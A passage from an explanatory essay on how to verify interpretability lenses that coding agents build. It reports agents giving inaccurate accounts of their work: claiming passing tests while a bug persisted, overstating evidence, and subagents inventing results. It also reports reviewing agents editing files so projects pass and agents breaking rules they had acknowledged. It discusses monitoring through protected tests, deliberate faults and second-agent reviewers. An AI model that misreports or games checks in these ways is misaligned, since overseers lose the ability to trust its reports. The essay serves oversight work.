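For the activation (0, 1), the correct result is (2, 1), but code that uses the transpose by mistake returns (0, 1). If the agent's test computes the expected result with the same function, it also gets (0, 1) and passes. A test that contains the hand-calculated answer (2, 1) fails and exposes the mistake.

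*ExplainBench* (2026), a benchmark for the explanations that coding agents give of their own changes, includes a case from ordinary software. A program was supposed to detect when a certain folder appeared in a list of folders, but the agent instead changed the code that looks for duplicates within the list. It added two tests and reported that all 59 tests had passed and that the problem was completely resolved, but the bug was still there. An agent that misreads "layer 20" as the activation entering block 20 could likewise write a dozen tests that all pass, because the code and the tests would share the same mistake.

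### Summaries that claim more than the logs

Most people who use an agent read its summary first, and some read nothing else. In one of the replications that Bai and colleagues reviewed, the agent looked for the circuit, or set of model components, that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. It wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, but its own output showed that the circuit alone retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, which is worse than retaining none. In another project, removing the supposedly important circuit had 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

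*ExplainBench* measured how misleading such summaries are. It gave a language model an agent's explanation of a bug fix, without the fix itself, and had it predict whether a certain test would pass afterwards. The explanations came from five agents working on 297 real bugs. When the fix was wrong, the explanation led the model to predict a pass 79.3 percent of the time. A person who also read the code would catch some of these wrong fixes. The agent that fixed the most bugs ranked only fourth for explanation quality, so skill at programming doesn't guarantee an accurate report.

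Kirgis and colleagues found less of this problem in a newer model. They read the raw logs and all the code, and found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented results to support a stronger claim. The agents mostly gave up attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. Subagents (helpers to which the main agent delegates work) invented or misreported results in five cases, all of which the main agent caught. But the main agent had explicit instructions to double-check its subagents, and the researchers could count only the misreports that someone noticed.

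### A specification and protected tests

The user can prevent most unstated choices by writing a specification before the agent starts. The table shows what one might contain for a J-lens on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 blocks numbered from 0 to 35.

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; stop if it does not load |
| Meaning of "layer 20" | The residual stream leaving block 20 |
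| Target | The residual stream leaving block 34 |
| Averaging | Sum over target positions, average over source positions, then average over prompts |
| Source positions left out | The first four and the last |
| Fitting text | 100 prompts of 128 tokens from a named file; no substitutes |
| Readout | The last token of the question, layers 10 to 34 |
| Score | Best rank among the accepted words; area under the pass@k curve up to *k* = 100 |
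| Tuning | On the development questions only |
| Runs | Log every run; report the first one with the final settings |

An agent may read such a list and still not follow it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged rules on exploration time and paper length, then broke them as the project went on. So the program itself should check as many entries as possible. For example, it can stop if the model's version is wrong or if the number of prompts used for fitting isn't 100.

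The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the tests. In early trials, MechEvalAgent's reviewing agents sometimes changed the source files so that a project would pass, although their instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues then restricted access to the files and used version control to detect changes. For a lens, the user can keep the numerical tests, the answer key and the scoring program in an account that the agent can't access. The agent submits its matrices and receives a score, any number of times on the development questions but only once on the held-out questions. Anthropic's published prompts are a poor choice for the held-out set, because an agent with internet access can read them.

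The comparison with a published lens should also be on the protected side. A poor match suggests an error, but a perfect match can also be suspicious. Two correct lenses fitted on different texts differ slightly, as the Olmo developer measured, so if a lens supposedly fitted on new text matches the published one to the last digit, the agent may have loaded the published file instead of computing its own.

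### Breaking the lens on purpose

The user can test whether an evaluation detects bad lenses by running it on some. Programmers do the same with ordinary software in mutation testing, where they deliberately introduce a fault and check that the tests fail.

| Deliberate fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Return no words | A score of exactly zero |
| Return the same ten common words every time | A score near zero |
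| Replace *J* with the identity | Exactly the logit lens's score |
| Transpose *J* | A much lower score |
| Exchange the answer keys of unrelated questions | A score at chance level |
| Put the intermediate into the prompt | The program rejects the question |
| Shift every layer by one | Perhaps almost no change |

Each of these checks takes a few lines of code and reuses the fitted matrices. *ExplainBench* includes a check like the first one, which requires a blank explanation to score zero. The common-words lens would expose the scoring program that finds "ant" in "want" if the lens's word list included "want". If the transposed matrix scored as well as the original, the evaluation would be measuring something other than the lens.

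A good evaluation may miss the last fault, as the Olmo developer's off-by-one error suggests. That fault is still worth including because it shows the user which kinds of mistake the score can't detect.

The evaluation also needs a lens that should pass, such as a published one with a known score on the same questions. Otherwise a program that rejects every lens would look excellent. Kirgis and colleagues had this problem with the AI reviewer in their setup, which never accepted a draft. Since both papers were bad, they couldn't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

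Someone other than the agent that wrote the evaluation should choose the faults, because that agent will tend to think of the ones it has already guarded against. A handful of faults is too few to estimate how many others the evaluation would miss. If it catches all of six randomly chosen faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/6), at 95 percent confidence). With 30 faults, the limit falls to about 10 percent. Both limits are optimistic because they assume a random sample, which real faults are not.

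### A fresh run from raw data

In a long project, the evaluation may use outdated files. For example, an agent may correct the averaging code while the evaluation still loads matrices saved before the fix. Rerunning everything on an empty machine, starting from the model and the raw text, would reveal this. It would also show whether the instructions are complete and whether the current code produces the reported number.

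Whoever does the rerun shouldn't know the expected result. MechEvalAgent's replicating agent has no access to the original report, and a separate agent compares the two sets of results afterwards. In the acronym project, the replicating agent followed the written instructions, used the whole dataset and got a different correlation, which revealed that the original analysis had used only 20 examples. The project's human reviewer had not noticed this.

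For a J-lens, the main burden is computing time. Repeating Goltsev's fit for the 7-billion-parameter model would take another five hours, although a fit on far fewer texts would be enough to check the code. Reusing the fitted matrices and rerunning only the evaluation would be faster, but it can't detect mistakes in the fitting.

### A second agent as reviewer

MechEvalAgent provides the most direct evidence on how many problems an agent can find in interpretability code. Its agents answer 23 yes-or-no questions about each project, such as whether the code runs, whether it carries out the stated plan and whether the finding holds on new data. Three of the study's authors answered the same questions, with one person per project. These reviewers identified 87 failures, and the agents found 67 of them plus 51 others that the reviewers had missed.

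If all of these failures were real, the human reviewers found 63 percent of the combined total and MechEvalAgent found 86 percent. Some were matters of interpretation, since MechEvalAgent often marked repeated blocks of code as redundant where the human reviewers saw no problem. The same reviewers rated its judgments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, though they were rating their own system. Some of the failures that only people found required understanding what a number was supposed to mean. One project's agent had reported a neuron's effect as +0.13, but this figure came from a single translation task, not the average over all tasks.

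The reviewer has to be able to run the code. The full system's agreement with human reviewers was above 80 percent, but it fell to about 45 percent on average when Bai and colleagues took away access to the code or the ability to run it. The restricted reviewers tended to mark too many items as failures, which would mainly have wasted the user's time.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on projects from their two research systems. For each of four kinds of fault, they assembled 100 projects with the fault and 100 without, adding some faults by hand. A language model then judged whether each project had the fault. When it saw only the finished paper, it was right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. When it also saw the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74 percent. It detected 78 percent of the faults and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the projects without them.

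At those rates, if 10 of 100 projects had a given fault, the reviewer would flag about eight of them along with 27 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The reviewer was a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better. The reviewer also only read the code and logs, whereas the auditing agent in *ExplainBench* runs tests on the program before and after a change and then corrects the explanation. That agent improved the explanations of all five agents at an average cost of five cents each.

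Reviewers are also less useful if they don't single out the main problem. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts raised later, including the hand-picked data. But they listed these among numerous minor points, and the agents responded with caveats instead of changing the experiments. A user testing a lens can ask the reviewer to estimate how much each problem would change the score, then correct the largest ones and rerun the evaluation to show their effect.

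Errors that both agents share are harder to catch. Two agents that read "expectation" in the J-lens formula as an average over all pairs will agree with each other and disagree with the reference code. MechEvalAgent missed 20 of the 87 failures, or 23 percent. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce this to about 5 percent if its errors were entirely independent, but would leave it at 23 percent if it missed the same failures. Bai and colleagues already ran their system three times and let a project pass an item only if all three runs passed it, so running it again would probably not find many of the 20 missed failures.

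None of these studies measured how often two agents make the same mistake. Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the weaknesses they had seen in Claude. But this was a single project, and the weaknesses were habits such as running experiments that were too small, not identical programming errors.

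It is safer to have the second agent write its own version from the specification, without seeing the first one's code or explanation, and then compare the numbers. A disagreement reveals an ambiguity that reading the code might not. If the specification is wrong, both versions will be wrong in the same way, and only an outside check, such as a published lens or a direct measurement on the network, can reveal the error.

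### Whether spot checks are enough

Doing all of this for every lens would make agents much less attractive. Bai and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. One could argue that agents now make so few mistakes that reading a few outputs is enough, and there is some evidence for this. Agents handle the engineering reliably, and those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues sometimes caught their own errors. When one agent's results on a second model seemed to reverse its main finding, it checked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues also cite their own recent finding that agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago.

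Nobody has measured how often an agent-built lens or its evaluation is seriously wrong. MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility failure in 28 of its 30 projects, but some of the projects were written by people, and the checklist counts a missing package or a repeated block of code as a failure.

Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on how much work will rely on the lens. Suppose that 5 percent of agent-built lenses had a serious fault and that a 2.2-hour review caught two thirds of these. The review would save time on average if an undetected fault wasted more than about 66 hours (2.2/(0.05 × 0.67)). A team that plans to spend a month on audits with the lens therefore needs the review, but someone exploring a model for an afternoon can skip it.

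Spot checks are good at finding faults that show up in individual outputs. Reading 20 lists would expose a lens that always returns commas, and probably the "ant" mistake too. But the lists would look normal if the agent had tuned the lens on the test questions, reported the best of 20 runs or used a different model without saying so. Reading more lists wouldn't reveal those faults, so someone has to check the logs.

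For casual use, a sensible minimum is to compare the lens with a published one, run two or three of the deliberately broken versions and read 20 random lists. This takes perhaps an hour, and an agent can do most of it if the user looks at the results. The protected questions, the fresh run and the independent second version are worth adding before publishing a result or using the lens to judge whether a model is safe. The specification is useful in either case, because the agent needs instructions anyway and a page of exact ones takes little longer to write than a vague paragraph.
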